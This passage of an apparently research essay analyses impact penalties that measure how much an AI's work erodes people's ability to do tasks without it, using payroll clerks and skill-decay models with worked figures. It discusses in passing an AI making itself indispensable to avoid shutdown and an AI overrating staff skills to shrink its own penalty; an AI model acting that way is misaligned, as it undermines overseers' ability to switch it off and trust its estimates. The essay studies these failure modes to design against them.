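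Adding skill to the state solves part of the problem. The clerk's chance of getting a tax calculation right can then depend on how recently they have done one, so the best policy is worth less when it starts from a state where skills have been neglected. The estimated loss is still too small, because the best policy also assumes perfect relearning. Under that policy, the clerk opens the right manual on the first morning and practises exactly the steps that have faded, but real clerks may not know which steps they have forgotten.

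The alternative is to predict what these particular people would do. The designer then computes $W$ by simulating the staff attempting the task and adding up the scores, with no maximisation. If the staff lose skill, their simulated work gets worse and $W$ falls. The accuracy of the model matters a great deal, because a penalty based on an idealised workforce does not protect people who fall short of the ideal.

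Existing papers already supply some of the parts such a model needs. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a person as learning a little from a task done with AI, in proportion to how much they have left to learn, and much more from a task done alone. In that model, repeated reliance on AI can also erode the skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) tracks a person's skill together with their tendency to delegate, which grows when assisted work seems to go better than independent work. Skill is not directly visible, and *More Than Irrational* (2025) offers one way to handle that. Its assistant estimates the person's hidden cognitive state and limits, and updates the estimate after observing what the person does.

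A model can also underestimate what people could do without the AI. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) hold people's policies fixed to isolate the assistant's effect, and acknowledge that real people may adapt. In a fallback calculation, a fixed policy would mean that clerks who can't run payroll on the first day never learn to. The model has to let people relearn, hire and improvise. It also has to rule out restarting the AI or buying another one, which is what they would most likely do first. Otherwise $W$ would measure how quickly the firm can get an AI running again.

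### Counting losses but not gains

Because of the $\max$ in the formula, only tasks that people have become worse at add to the penalty. If the AI teaches the clerks a quicker way to do payroll by hand, $W$ rises above the baseline and the penalty stays at zero. An absolute difference, as in attainable utility preservation, would penalize the AI as much for teaching as for causing an equal amount of forgetting, so it would do best by leaving people exactly as capable as they would have been without it.

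Turner and colleagues penalised gains to stop an agent from disabling its off switch. That reason doesn't apply to $W$, which already assumes the AI is off, so disabling the switch gains the AI nothing on this measure. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't discourage disabling the switch, and adding "switch off the AI" to the task list wouldn't help. Protecting the switch requires a separate term. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes one in a design for agents that accept correction. The design ranks, in strict order of priority, deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task reward, and it uses a version of attainable utility preservation for low impact.

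Taking the $\max$ separately for each task also means that a gain on one task can't cancel a loss on another. An AI that makes the clerks better at budgeting still gets the full penalty for their lost ability to run payroll. But gains and losses can cancel within a task. If an AI causes clerks to forget half of how to run payroll but writes a manual that makes up for it, $W$ doesn't change. That seems right if the question is whether wages would go out, but if the clerks' skill matters for its own sake, it needs to be a separate task.

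### The baselines, and retraining as offsetting

With the starting state as baseline, the AI is penalized if people become less capable without it than they were when it arrived. If a payroll clerk decides to become a teacher, the firm's $W$ falls and the AI is penalized for a decision it had no part in. It would score better by making it harder for her to leave, just as an agent with this baseline can score better by taking sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody eats it.

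The stepwise inaction baseline compares the firm with one in which the AI did all its earlier work but skipped this month's payroll, so the clerks do it themselves and get some practice. The difference in their skill is small, perhaps smaller than the errors in the simulation, but it recurs every month while they still have skill to lose. Once they have forgotten the job, it is forgotten in both versions, so the penalty falls towards zero and the AI gains nothing by teaching them again.

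The unsafe no-op is worse here than in the example of the car on a winding road. The road was already winding when the agent started driving, but in the firm the AI's own work makes stopping dangerous. The penalty therefore weakens as the firm comes to depend more on the AI. After years of delegation, skipping a month leaves wages unpaid and drives staff away, so the baseline state has a low $W$, and almost anything else the AI did that month looks harmless by comparison.

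A stepwise comparison would probably also miss the tipping point in Huang and Vishnoi's model, where small differences in initial skill or reliance can lead to very different long-run skill. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low long-run skill. The tipping point arises because reliance and skill affect each other while the AI is available. Calculating $W$ involves turning the AI off in both branches, which stops that feedback, so the comparison would treat a step towards the tipping point much like any other step.

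The inaction baseline, in which the AI never acts, is the best of the three here. With this baseline, the penalty counts trainees who would have learned the job if the AI hadn't done it, but not clerks who would have left anyway. It also gives the AI no reason to interfere, at least in a world without chance, because an AI that does nothing stays in the baseline state, where the penalty is zero, and the penalty can't be negative. Krakovna and colleagues proved a similar result for their future-task method, which rewards an agent for being able to reach a randomly drawn goal, but only once a reference agent that started from the baseline state has reached it too. Their proof uses the fact that the later of the two arrival times is never earlier than the reference agent's, so it works equally well if both agents are people with the AI switched off.

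The AI can be penalized for chance events it didn't cause. Suppose a clerk has a 10% chance of leaving for reasons unrelated to the AI, and the firm can run payroll without the AI only if she stays. The baseline value, averaged over both outcomes, is 0.9. If she leaves, the actual value is 0 and the AI receives a penalty of 0.9. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a baseline in which the same chance events happen as in the actual world, so that she leaves in both, but they say it is unclear how to do that outside a simulation.

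The usual objection to the inaction baseline is that it encourages offsetting, as when an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. For fallback capacity, offsetting can mean retraining people. An AI that has eroded the clerks' skills receives a penalty every month until the clerks are as capable as they would have been without it, so it can reduce its total penalty by teaching them, writing down the procedures or handing back some of the work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where offsetting is desirable. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. With the inaction baseline, the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

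Retraining the clerks resembles closing the door if we accept their test, which is whether the effect that the agent undoes is part of its objective. The firm's objective was to get wages paid, and the clerks' forgetting was not part of it. Lindner and colleagues propose a causal test, in which the agent should leave alone whatever follows from completing its task and may undo the rest. The answer then depends on how someone words the task. If the task is "wages are paid", the forgetting doesn't follow from it, because the clerks could have paid the wages. If the task is "the AI pays the wages", the forgetting does follow, and the agent should leave it alone.

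Some retraining would be unwelcome no matter how the task is worded. A firm may have automated payroll so that its clerks could move to better jobs, and an AI that keeps calling them back for practice would defeat that purpose. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people have made decisions that depend on them. They suggest that giving the agent a reason to undo only recent effects, within a limited window, may be a reasonable compromise. For skills, the window would have to last months or years, because that is how long people take to forget them. After that, it makes more sense to train new people than to recall the old ones.

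The inaction baseline has a weakness that retraining can't fix. If the firm hadn't installed this AI, it might well have bought a competitor's, and the clerks would have forgotten payroll anyway. The penalty would then be zero, which correctly measures what this AI caused but doesn't help a firm that wants clerks who can run payroll. Every supplier could also argue that its own AI made no difference. To measure the loss from delegation itself, a designer can use a baseline in which no AI took over the task.

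### The nearest precedents

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to $W$. Its agent acts alone until it finishes, and then others act in the world it leaves behind. The agent's final reward includes the value they can expect to obtain, averaged over a probability distribution of value functions. These functions can describe people with different abilities, who need not behave optimally. One variant replaces each value $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than in the starting state $s_0$ but gains none for leaving them better off. This is a losses-only penalty with a starting-state baseline, because $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ equals $V(s_0) - \max(0, V(s_0) - V(s'))$ and the agent can't change $V(s_0)$.

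They tested the approach in grid worlds. In one version, two agents work at the same time and both need the only key to a factory. An agent that ignores the other leaves with the key, scoring −24 while the other scores −123. If it gives the other's reward just over 1% of the weight it gives its own, it returns the key, scoring −25 while the other scores −33. In these tests, what the other agents can do depends on keys and tools, not on whether they have kept in practice. A test of fallback capacity would need people whose skills fade while the agent works, and no one seems to have run one.

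The timing of this extra reward also matters. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues apply it only when the agent finishes, and they note that an agent can sometimes avoid a bad final score by never finishing. A penalty at every step can have the opposite effect, because an AI that has caused a large loss can end its penalties by quitting, just when people are least able to cope. The future-task method offers a possible solution. It multiplies its extra reward by $1-\gamma$ at ordinary steps and by 1 at the final step, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. If a designer weights $d_W$ the same way, the total penalty for remaining in a state forever is $(1-\gamma)(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = 1$ times the loss, the same as the penalty for ending in that state.

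Yang and colleagues study AI assistants that help one person at the expense of a bystander. They measure the bystander's empowerment, which is how much information the bystander's actions carry about what happens next, and compare it with what it would be alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of their generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. They argue that penalties based on reachability miss this, because a state can remain reachable while only the assistant's actions lead there. $W$ avoids that problem because it is measured with the assistant turned off, whereas Yang and colleagues leave it running. Empowerment needs no task list, but as Krakovna and colleagues note, it can stay the same when one option replaces another. Clerks who lose the ability to do payroll but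 learn to write prompts might have as much empowerment as before.

*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes driving assistance that accounts for its effect on the driver's unassisted skill. In two studies with 60 learners, who practised parallel parking and racing in a simulator, it improved unassisted driving up to seven times as much as standard shared control did. The method rewards learning a new skill, whereas a fallback penalty would discourage losing an existing one. Still, it suggests that an assistant can pursue this kind of goal with real people, not only in a grid world.

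The closest idea in work on shutting AI down comes from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which calls a system shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. A system is obedient if it shuts down whenever a person asks it to. It ensures vigilance if the person always asks for shutdown when, given what they know, continuing would be worse for them than stopping. It is cautious if $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$, where $U$ is the person's utility, $S=0$ means that the system and any agents it created have shut down, and zero is a neutral level. Without the caution condition, a system could obey every request, keep its user fully informed and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a sensible person doesn't ask to turn off something they can't do without.

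They also show that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which roughly means that having the AI is never worse than shutting it down, even if the person's goals had been different. The equivalence holds for changes in goals that leave the person vigilant. Non-obstruction is a weaker protection than shutdown instructability because it doesn't require caution. An AI that has left its users helpless can be non-obstructive, since turning it off would make them worse off.

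Caution sets a threshold for one total, so savings the payroll AI has already made for the firm could outweigh the clerks' inability to take over. $d_W$ counts the loss on payroll whatever else the AI has achieved, but allows a large enough task reward to justify it. Carey and Everitt suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task method as ways to promote caution without knowing exactly what people value. As published, both methods measure what the agent can attain, so they don't close the loophole. They would work better with $W$ in place of the agent's values.

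### Whether the penalty is well defined

The penalty is mathematically well defined once a designer has fixed a world model, a set of tasks, their weights and a baseline. Every $W$ is then a number between 0 and 1, and so is the penalty. But the formula gives no way to choose these inputs, and two designers could get very different penalties for the same firm.

The world model is the hardest part, because it has to predict how skills fade during delegation and recover afterwards. Exact calculations quickly become impractical even in environments without people. Krakovna and colleagues' exact future-task method ran out of memory on a grid puzzle with three boxes, and an agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. Simulating people's likely behaviour is easier than finding their best behaviour, but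 the results are only useful if the model is right. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent that judges its impact using its own world model has an incentive to change that model. Here the AI would have an incentive to overrate the clerks' skills, so the estimates of $W$ should come from a source it can't influence, such as withdrawal tests.

The designer also has to specify what remains in place when the AI stops. If a script the AI wrote keeps paying wages, $W$ stays high. This is reasonable if the script is a spreadsheet macro that the clerks understand and can repair, but not if it is a copy of the AI running under another name. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown, which includes any agents that the system created, is a sensible starting point.

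Overman and Bayati adjust the scale of the penalty as the agent runs, with guarantees on how often the agent breaks the rules. Their method allows any scoring function in place of the agent's values, so $W$ could be used. But the adjustment depends on detecting violations, and people may not discover a lost skill for years. Some designers may prefer to build a probability of AI failure into the objective instead of using a penalty.

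The task list may be the most awkward requirement. Turner and colleagues could use random goals because those goals overlapped, but skills overlap much less. A clerk who forgets how to do payroll can still do almost everything else, so a random set of tasks would mostly miss the loss. Someone has to list the tasks that matter, and side-effect penalties were supposed to make that kind of list unnecessary.

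## A worked example of a team that delegates for three years

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) gives a model of how skill fades and recovers that is simple enough to solve by hand. This section applies it to an invented team that hands 80% of its work to an AI for three years. The equations for skill and output come from the paper, but the penalties calculated from them are new, and nobody has checked them against real workers.

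### The skill model

Let $S$ be how much a person produces in a year without AI. It changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\, S_{\max}(1-u) - \kappa S$$

The left side is the rate at which skill changes. $S_{\max}$ is the skill someone eventually reaches by doing all the work unaided, and setting it to 1 makes $S$ a fraction of full unaided output. The share of work delegated to the AI is $u$, so the person still practises on the remaining $1-u$. The rate $\kappa$, here 0.3 a year, controls how fast practice builds skill (the first term) and how fast skill fades (the second). Skill drifts towards zero if someone delegates everything and towards 0.2 if they delegate 80%. After the AI stops, the gap to full skill halves every $\ln 2/0.3 \approx 2.3$ years.

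Output with the AI is

$$p = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

The first term is the work people do themselves and the second is the work they do through the AI. In the second term, $\alpha$ is what the tool contributes regardless of who uses it, $\beta$ is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill, and $\gamma$ reduces the benefit of each further bit of delegation. This $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated to the scaling factor and discount factor in the penalty formulas. The example uses $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, which reduces the formula to $p = S + 1.5u - u^2$. With a discount rate $\delta$ of 0.1 a year, output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today.

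### Steady-state loss and the augmentation trap

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who knows exactly how their skill will fade may still delegate so much that they end up less productive than before they had AI. They call this steady-state loss. With $\beta = 1$ and the rates above, it happens when $\alpha$ is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range AI isn't worth using, and above it the worker ends up more productive than before. Catrinescu (2026) rebuilt the model in *The Capability Transfer* and got the same two thresholds.

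At $\alpha = 1$, the best choice is to delegate 12.5% of the work. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11, then falls to 0.98 as skill fades. The choice is rational because the early gains are worth more than the small permanent loss.

Steady-state loss becomes the augmentation trap when someone else decides how much the worker delegates and the worker is worse off over a career than without AI. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years sets delegation at 26%, while a worker planning ten years ahead would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. A firm can also overuse AI because it ignores the value of the worker's skill elsewhere, such as in finding another job. In the model, workers who decide for themselves never fall into the trap, provided they account for the full value of their skill.

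Another result is that when a tool largely replaces skill ($\beta$ well below 1), less skilled workers gain most from it, so they delegate more and lose skill, which makes delegating still more attractive. Some end up with no skill at all, while their more skilled colleagues hardly use the tool and reach their full potential.

These results depend on the assumption that using AI always reduces the build-up of skill, which rules out AI tutors. The model also leaves out new skills that people might gain, such as judging AI output. Caosun and Aral compared their division between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with published experiments, but they say the comparison does not test the predictions about skill erosion.

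### Three years at 80% delegation

The team starts with full skill. Its skill after $t$ years is $S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8e^{-0.3t}$, which gives 0.79 after one year, 0.64 after two and 0.53 after three.

Assisted output is $S + 0.56$. It starts at 1.56 and is still 1.09 at the end of year three, so a manager who compares it with output before the AI sees an improvement throughout the three years. It drops below 1 after about four years and eventually settles at 0.76.

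Delegating 80% is a poor choice in this model. With $\delta = 0.1$ the best share is 37.5%, which leads to a long-run output of 1.05. Even someone who cared only about today's output would stop at 75%, because $1.5u - u^2$ peaks there. The team's 80% must therefore come from something like a company mandate or habit. If the team delegated 80% forever, its discounted output would equal 9.6 years of full unaided output, compared with 10 without AI. Workers whose managers imposed that share would be worse off than if they had never had the AI, as in the augmentation trap.

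### What the penalty comes to

Suppose the AI stops at the end of year three. The comparison is with a team that never delegated and still has a skill of 1. The shortfall starts at $1-S$, or 0.475, and shrinks at rate $\kappa$ as the team practises. Adding up the discounted shortfall gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta\tau}(1-S)\,e^{-\kappa\tau}\,d\tau = \frac{1-S}{\delta+\kappa} = \frac{0.475}{0.4} \approx 1.19$$

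The team has lost the equivalent of 1.19 years, or about 14 months, of full output. Multiplying by $\delta$ converts this loss to about 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale of the penalty $d_W$ defined earlier.

Discounted to the day the team adopted the AI, the extra output from using it over the three years is worth 0.78 years and the later loss is worth 0.88 years. If the AI stops at the end of the three years, the team would have done slightly better without it.

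**Reachability.** A reachability penalty needs a target, such as getting the team's skill back to at least 0.9. Catrinescu uses that figure as the threshold for senior staff, though it is an assumption there too. The time needed is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{1-S}{1-0.9} = \frac{\ln 4.75}{0.3} \approx 5.2 \text{ years}$$

With a reachability discount of 0.9 a year, the target's reachability is $0.9^{5.2} \approx 0.58$, compared with 1 for the team that never delegated. The penalty is therefore 0.42. Without discounting, the penalty is zero, because the delegating team is certain to get back to 0.9 eventually.

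The penalty depends heavily on the choice of target. The team's skill stays above 0.9 for the first five months, so a penalty with a target of 0.9 would miss all the loss in that period. With a target of exactly 1, the penalty would be at its maximum for a team that had delegated for even a single day, because practice always closes only part of the remaining gap and the team would never quite get back to 1.

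The attainable-utility penalty of Turner and colleagues measures changes in the agent's own options, so it is zero for any goal that the AI can meet alone, as in the payroll example.

If the goal is the team's total output as the model defines it, the penalty is not zero. Assisted output is $S$ plus an amount that depends only on $u$, so losing a unit of skill lowers output equally whether the AI is on or off, and the loss is again 1.19. The two losses match only because $\beta = 1$. With delegation held at 80%, the loss in assisted output would be 0.71 if $\beta$ were 0.5 and 0.24 if it were 0. The less the AI needs the team's skill, the less of the team's lost skill shows up in measurements taken with the AI running.

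**Stepwise penalties.** A stepwise penalty compares each moment of delegation with doing that moment's work unaided. Delegating lowers skill by $\kappa u = 0.24$ a year relative to practising, and each unit of lost skill reduces later output by $1/(\delta+\kappa) = 2.5$ years' worth. The penalty therefore grows by 0.6 a year, reaching 1.8 after three years, although the team has lost only 1.19.

The difference arises because the penalty at each step is calculated as if the AI stopped at that moment. The penalty in year one includes output the team would have lost in years two and three, when the AI was still working. Skill also drifts towards the level that current practice supports, whatever its earlier level, so a gap that opens on the first day shrinks to 41% of its size by the end of year three. Scaling the penalty down would not fix this, because the mismatch grows over time. After ten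 years the stepwise penalties add up to 6.0, while the actual loss is 1.9.

For the payroll clerks discussed earlier, the stepwise penalty fell towards zero once they had forgotten the job. In this example it stays at 0.6 a year because unaided practice helps people most when they have least skill. Real clerks who have forgotten payroll, however, might learn very little from a month of trying on their own.

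### Half or all of the work

The table repeats the calculation for a team that delegates half its work and one that delegates all of it. Output is in units of full unaided output per year, and losses are in years of that output.

| | Delegates 50% | Delegates 80% | Delegates 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill after three years | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Assisted output at the start | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
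| Assisted output after three years | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Assisted output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Loss of unaided output if the AI stops after three years | 0.74 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Years to regain a skill of 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Reachability penalty, discounted | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Reachability penalty, undiscounted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise penalties added up | 1.13 | 1.80 | 2.25 |

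The team that delegates half its work never produces less than it did before the AI, so the problem doesn't show in its output. But if it lost access to the AI after three years, it would lose about nine months of output. Going from 50% to 100% delegation doubles the loss of unaided output but raises the discounted reachability penalty by less than half. The penalty rises more slowly because reachability depends on recovery time, and the last stretch back to 0.9 takes equally long wherever the team starts.

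### If people relearn more slowly than they forget

All these figures assume that people learn and forget at the same rate, $\kappa$, which makes the result look less sensitive to the rate than it is. Catrinescu uses $\kappa = 0.2$, and Caosun and Aral use 0.1 for expertise that takes about a decade to build. For the team that delegates 80%, the loss of unaided output is 1.04 years at $\kappa = 0.1$, 1.20 at 0.2 and 1.19 at 0.3. A lower rate leaves the team with more skill at year three but also slows relearning, and the two effects nearly cancel.

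Actual forgetting rates probably vary much more than this. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a similar model to four areas of work and study and gets rates that differ by a factor of about 25. Each rate comes from a single measured decline, so the fits can't show whether skill fades along the predicted curve.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, gives learning and forgetting separate rates, $\kappa_L$ and $\kappa_F$. People in that model work either with AI or without it. For someone who divides their time, the natural extension is

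$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa_L(1-u)(1-S) - \kappa_F\, u\, S$$

This is the same as Caosun and Aral's equation when the two rates are equal. The loss if the AI stops becomes $(1-S)/(\delta+\kappa_L)$.

If the team relearns at half the original speed ($\kappa_L = 0.15$) but forgets at the same rate, its skill after three years is 0.51, almost the same as the original team's, so a withdrawal test at that point would barely distinguish the two. But the loss rises from 1.19 to 1.97 years of output, and getting back to 0.9 takes 10.6 years instead of 5.2. The discounted reachability penalty rises from 0.42 to 0.67. If the team instead forgets at half speed and relearns at the original speed, its skill after three years is 0.72 and the loss is 0.70 years of output.

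Lambiotte finds a similar asymmetry in a modeled population whose members copy their more successful peers. Once everyone relies on AI, the population returns to unaided work only if people who give up AI regain enough skill before they switch back to it. That depends on how fast they relearn, not on how fast their skills faded. With one set of parameter values, the payoff of AI-assisted work has to fall below 32% of an expert's unaided output before the population returns. Doubling the learning rate raises that threshold to 49%.

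The stepwise penalty also stays at a steady 0.6 a year only if the team loses and relearns skill at the same rate. With separate rates, it varies with the team's current skill, and for the slow relearners it totals 2.48 over the three years, still more than the actual loss. The learning rate may not be constant either. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, people learn fastest when the AI is moderately reliable, so a better AI could slow their learning. The undiscounted reachability penalty is zero at any positive relearning rate, and would be positive only if the team might never get back to 0.9.

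## Relearning costs and when a loss counts as irreversible

For the team that delegated 80% of its work for three years, the reachability penalty was 0.42 with discounting and zero without it, although the team had lost the same skill in both cases. The results differ because the reachability discount $\gamma_r$ makes the penalty depend on how long people need to relearn.

### What the discount measures

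With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty counts only losses that people might never undo. If a payroll team is certain to relearn its job eventually, its loss of skill adds nothing to the penalty, whether relearning takes three weeks or thirty years.

When $\gamma_r$ is below 1, the penalty depends on how long relearning takes. If people would have had a capacity today without the AI, and are certain to regain it after $T$ steps, the penalty is $1-\gamma_r^T$. With monthly steps and $\gamma_r = 0.97$, the penalty is 0.09 for three months of relearning and 0.17 for six months, so at first it grows almost in proportion to the time. It later flattens, reaching 0.97 for ten years and 0.999 for twenty, so a designer who cares about the difference between ten and twenty years needs a $\gamma_r$ closer to 1.

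The discount can be based on the risk of an emergency rather than on taste. Suppose people start relearning a skill today, and each month there is a 3% chance of an emergency that requires it. If relearning takes $T$ months, the chance of getting through them without an emergency is $0.97^T$, which is the discounted reachability. The penalty is then the chance that people need the skill before they have it back.

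The discount counts only time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a state one step away may be very expensive to reach, and suggest adding a term for that expense. Relearning also takes money and teaching, but two firms that each need three months get the same penalty even if only one has to hire a trainer. Adding the trainer's fee would fix this, but the designer would then have to put a dollar value on a month of delay.

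### Regaining a skill before a deadline

Often people know when they will need a skill. Wages are due at the end of the month, for example. *C-Learning* (2020), a paper on training agents to reach goals, works with the probability that an agent reaches a goal in at most $h$ steps. The equivalent for people, with the AI switched off, is

$$A_H(x;y,h) = P\big(N_H(x;y) \le h\big)$$

where $N_H(x;y)$ is the number of steps they would take to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The penalty is the drop in this probability compared with the baseline. Nobody appears to have used such a penalty for human skills.

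The deadline $h$ is how long the work can wait. A tax return can wait for months, but a pilot whose autopilot fails has seconds, which is too little time to relearn a skill. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) accepts that people who have to take over from AI could recover their skills, but argues that they don't have time to do so at that moment.

Discounted reachability is only a rough guide to whether people will meet a deadline. *SUN* (2026), another paper on goal-reaching agents, proves that the chance of arriving within $n$ steps is at least $R - \gamma_r^{\,n+1}$, because arrivals after step $n$ can add at most $\gamma_r^{\,n+1}$ to $R$. If clerks are certain to relearn payroll in exactly three months, their reachability is 0.91 with monthly steps and $\gamma_r = 0.97$. The bound then guarantees only a 24% chance that they relearn it within a year, although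 the real chance is 100%. When the deadline is known, it is better to calculate the probability of meeting it directly.

A longer deadline can hurt people only if they depart from the best policy, as real people sometimes do. *C-Learning* describes how an agent that knows its deadline might avoid the goal when it has plenty of time. Clerks who have a year to relearn payroll may not open the manual until the eleventh month, and a model of their behaviour should allow for that.

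### Who can restore the skill

How long recovery takes depends largely on who is left to carry it out. Recovery is easiest when the same people can practise again. Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the simplest to remedy, in principle, of the three harms they describe, because people can resume the practice that AI displaced. They also consider it the easiest to notice, because people start failing assessments they used to pass.

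If the people who would take over from an AI system have left, or never learned the job, someone who still has the skill must teach their replacements. If nobody has it, the replacements must work it out from records, and they may fail.

*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) shows why it matters who is available to make repairs. Rahaman and colleagues train a function to give higher values to states that tend to come later, such as rooms with more broken vases, and penalise an agent for steps that raise the value. If the training data came from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending pottery, broken vases would tend to become whole and the function would give intact vases the higher value. They avoid this by collecting data from an agent that acts at random. That standard is too harsh for human skills, because clerks who pressed keys at random would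 never relearn payroll. A loss of skill should instead be judged by whether the people available with the AI off could reverse it. The AI itself doesn't count, however well it teaches.

The table gives invented figures for a firm's payroll, with a monthly discount of 0.97. Each penalty assumes that without the AI the firm could run payroll today.

| What the firm has lost | What recovery takes | Undiscounted | Discounted | Deadline of 6 months | Deadline of 18 months |
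|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its clerks are out of practice | 2 months of practice | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Its clerks have left, but another office can teach new ones | 12 months of teaching | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody can do the job, and the records are incomplete | 36 months of work, with a 50% chance of success | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

A firm can drop from the second row to the third in a day, when the last person at the other office retires. Tests of the firm's own staff would miss this because their skills haven't changed. The number of people who can still teach the job is therefore worth tracking separately. This also applies to industrial know-how that only a few people at a company hold.

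People may also be able to relearn a skill but never start. In Lambiotte's model, people who give up AI must regain skill before others have much reason to copy them. The population returns to unaided work only if each person who quits leads, on average, more than one other to quit before going back to AI. A period of low AI prices can therefore leave a population reliant on AI even after prices rise again. Lambiotte describes lost skill as a switching cost of leaving AI that grows the longer people have used it. This obstacle to starting disappears if all AI stops at once, but it matters to a society that wants to be able to refuse AI.

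### Evidence on forgetting and relearning

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a measure of memory called savings, which is the share of the original learning time that people save when they learn the same thing again. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of someone who needed 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later, a saving of 20%. Savings convert directly into the relearning time that a penalty needs:

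$$T_{\text{relearn}} = (1-\text{savings}) \times T_{\text{learn}}$$

If a clerk took a year to learn payroll and relearning it would take 75% less time, a savings of 75%, the clerk would need three months to relearn it. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, prove that savings don't depend on how well or how long someone first studied, which would make it easier to compare staff with different training.

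The evidence behind the savings measure is narrow. Dros tested only himself, spending 70 hours learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them after gaps of between 20 minutes and 31 days. His results resembled those of Ebbinghaus, who had also tested only himself. After Ebbinghaus, psychologists largely abandoned the measure as unreliable, though it has come back into use in versions in which people relearn only half the material.

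Studies with longer gaps also found that relearning was faster than the original learning, but they had very few participants. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes how Swift practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another experimenter, Hill, tested his own typing 25 and 50 years after learning it, the second time when he was over 80. Both had lost speed or accuracy, but relearned in less time than they had taken to learn.

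There is far more evidence on forgetting than on relearning. Tatel reviews a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. People tested within a day had lost almost nothing, while those tested after more than a year had lost 1.4 standard deviations. Only about four of the 189 results covered gaps that long, and half covered gaps of a week or less.

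*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 1,344 results and many more long gaps without practice. It estimates that, for skills with a physical component, people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice if the test scores accuracy, and after about 13 months if it scores speed. A test that only times people will tend to understate the loss. These figures are at best a starting point for payroll clerks, because most office work has little physical component and experienced staff may forget more slowly than people fresh from a training course.

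Forgetting rates are also a poor guide to how much effort relearning takes. *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007) measured both. The researchers trained 192 people for about 17 hours on a simulation of naval warfare, then kept them away from it for eight weeks. People whose training included more breaks lost no skill, while those who had trained in longer blocks did. The two groups then relearned at similar rates. The researchers also offered some participants videos to rehearse with during the gap, and only 22 of the 76 who had a choice watched any. A relearning estimate that assumes people will practise voluntarily is probably too optimistic.

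*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* predicts that, as with other lost skills, people will relearn skills lost through AI delegation faster than they first learned them. That seems likely, but the studies above tested people who had stopped doing a task, not people who kept producing the work with a machine's help.

### A model in which dependence is almost permanent

*The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, gives a much bleaker picture of recovery. In their model a person's skill $H$, between 0 and 1, changes according to

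$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

Here $D$ is the share of work the person delegates, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\beta$ is a forgetting rate. The symbols have different meanings in Caosun and Aral's model. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn.

The important difference from Caosun and Aral's model is the factor $(H+\varepsilon)$. In their model, people learn fastest when they have the most to learn. In this model, people also need some skill to learn quickly, so someone at zero learns about 25 times more slowly than someone halfway to full skill.

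In a second equation, delegation grows whenever the AI's capability $K$ exceeds the person's skill, and it grows faster when other people delegate too. As long as $K$ is below 1, the level of a fully skilled person, the model has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. The second is nearly absorbing because people who delegate everything get no practice and learn nothing, and if they cut back on delegation, they learn very slowly at first.

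Park and colleagues find a threshold by simulating 100 people with some random variation. Average skill stays above 0.8 while $K$ is below 0.8, but falls to 0.59 at $K=0.85$ and 0.16 at $K=0.90$. Without random variation, the tipping point is $K=1$, but the variation lowers it. The paper estimates $K$ for real systems by dividing an AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. By this measure, current models are well past the threshold.

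They also simulate two remedies at $K=0.9$:

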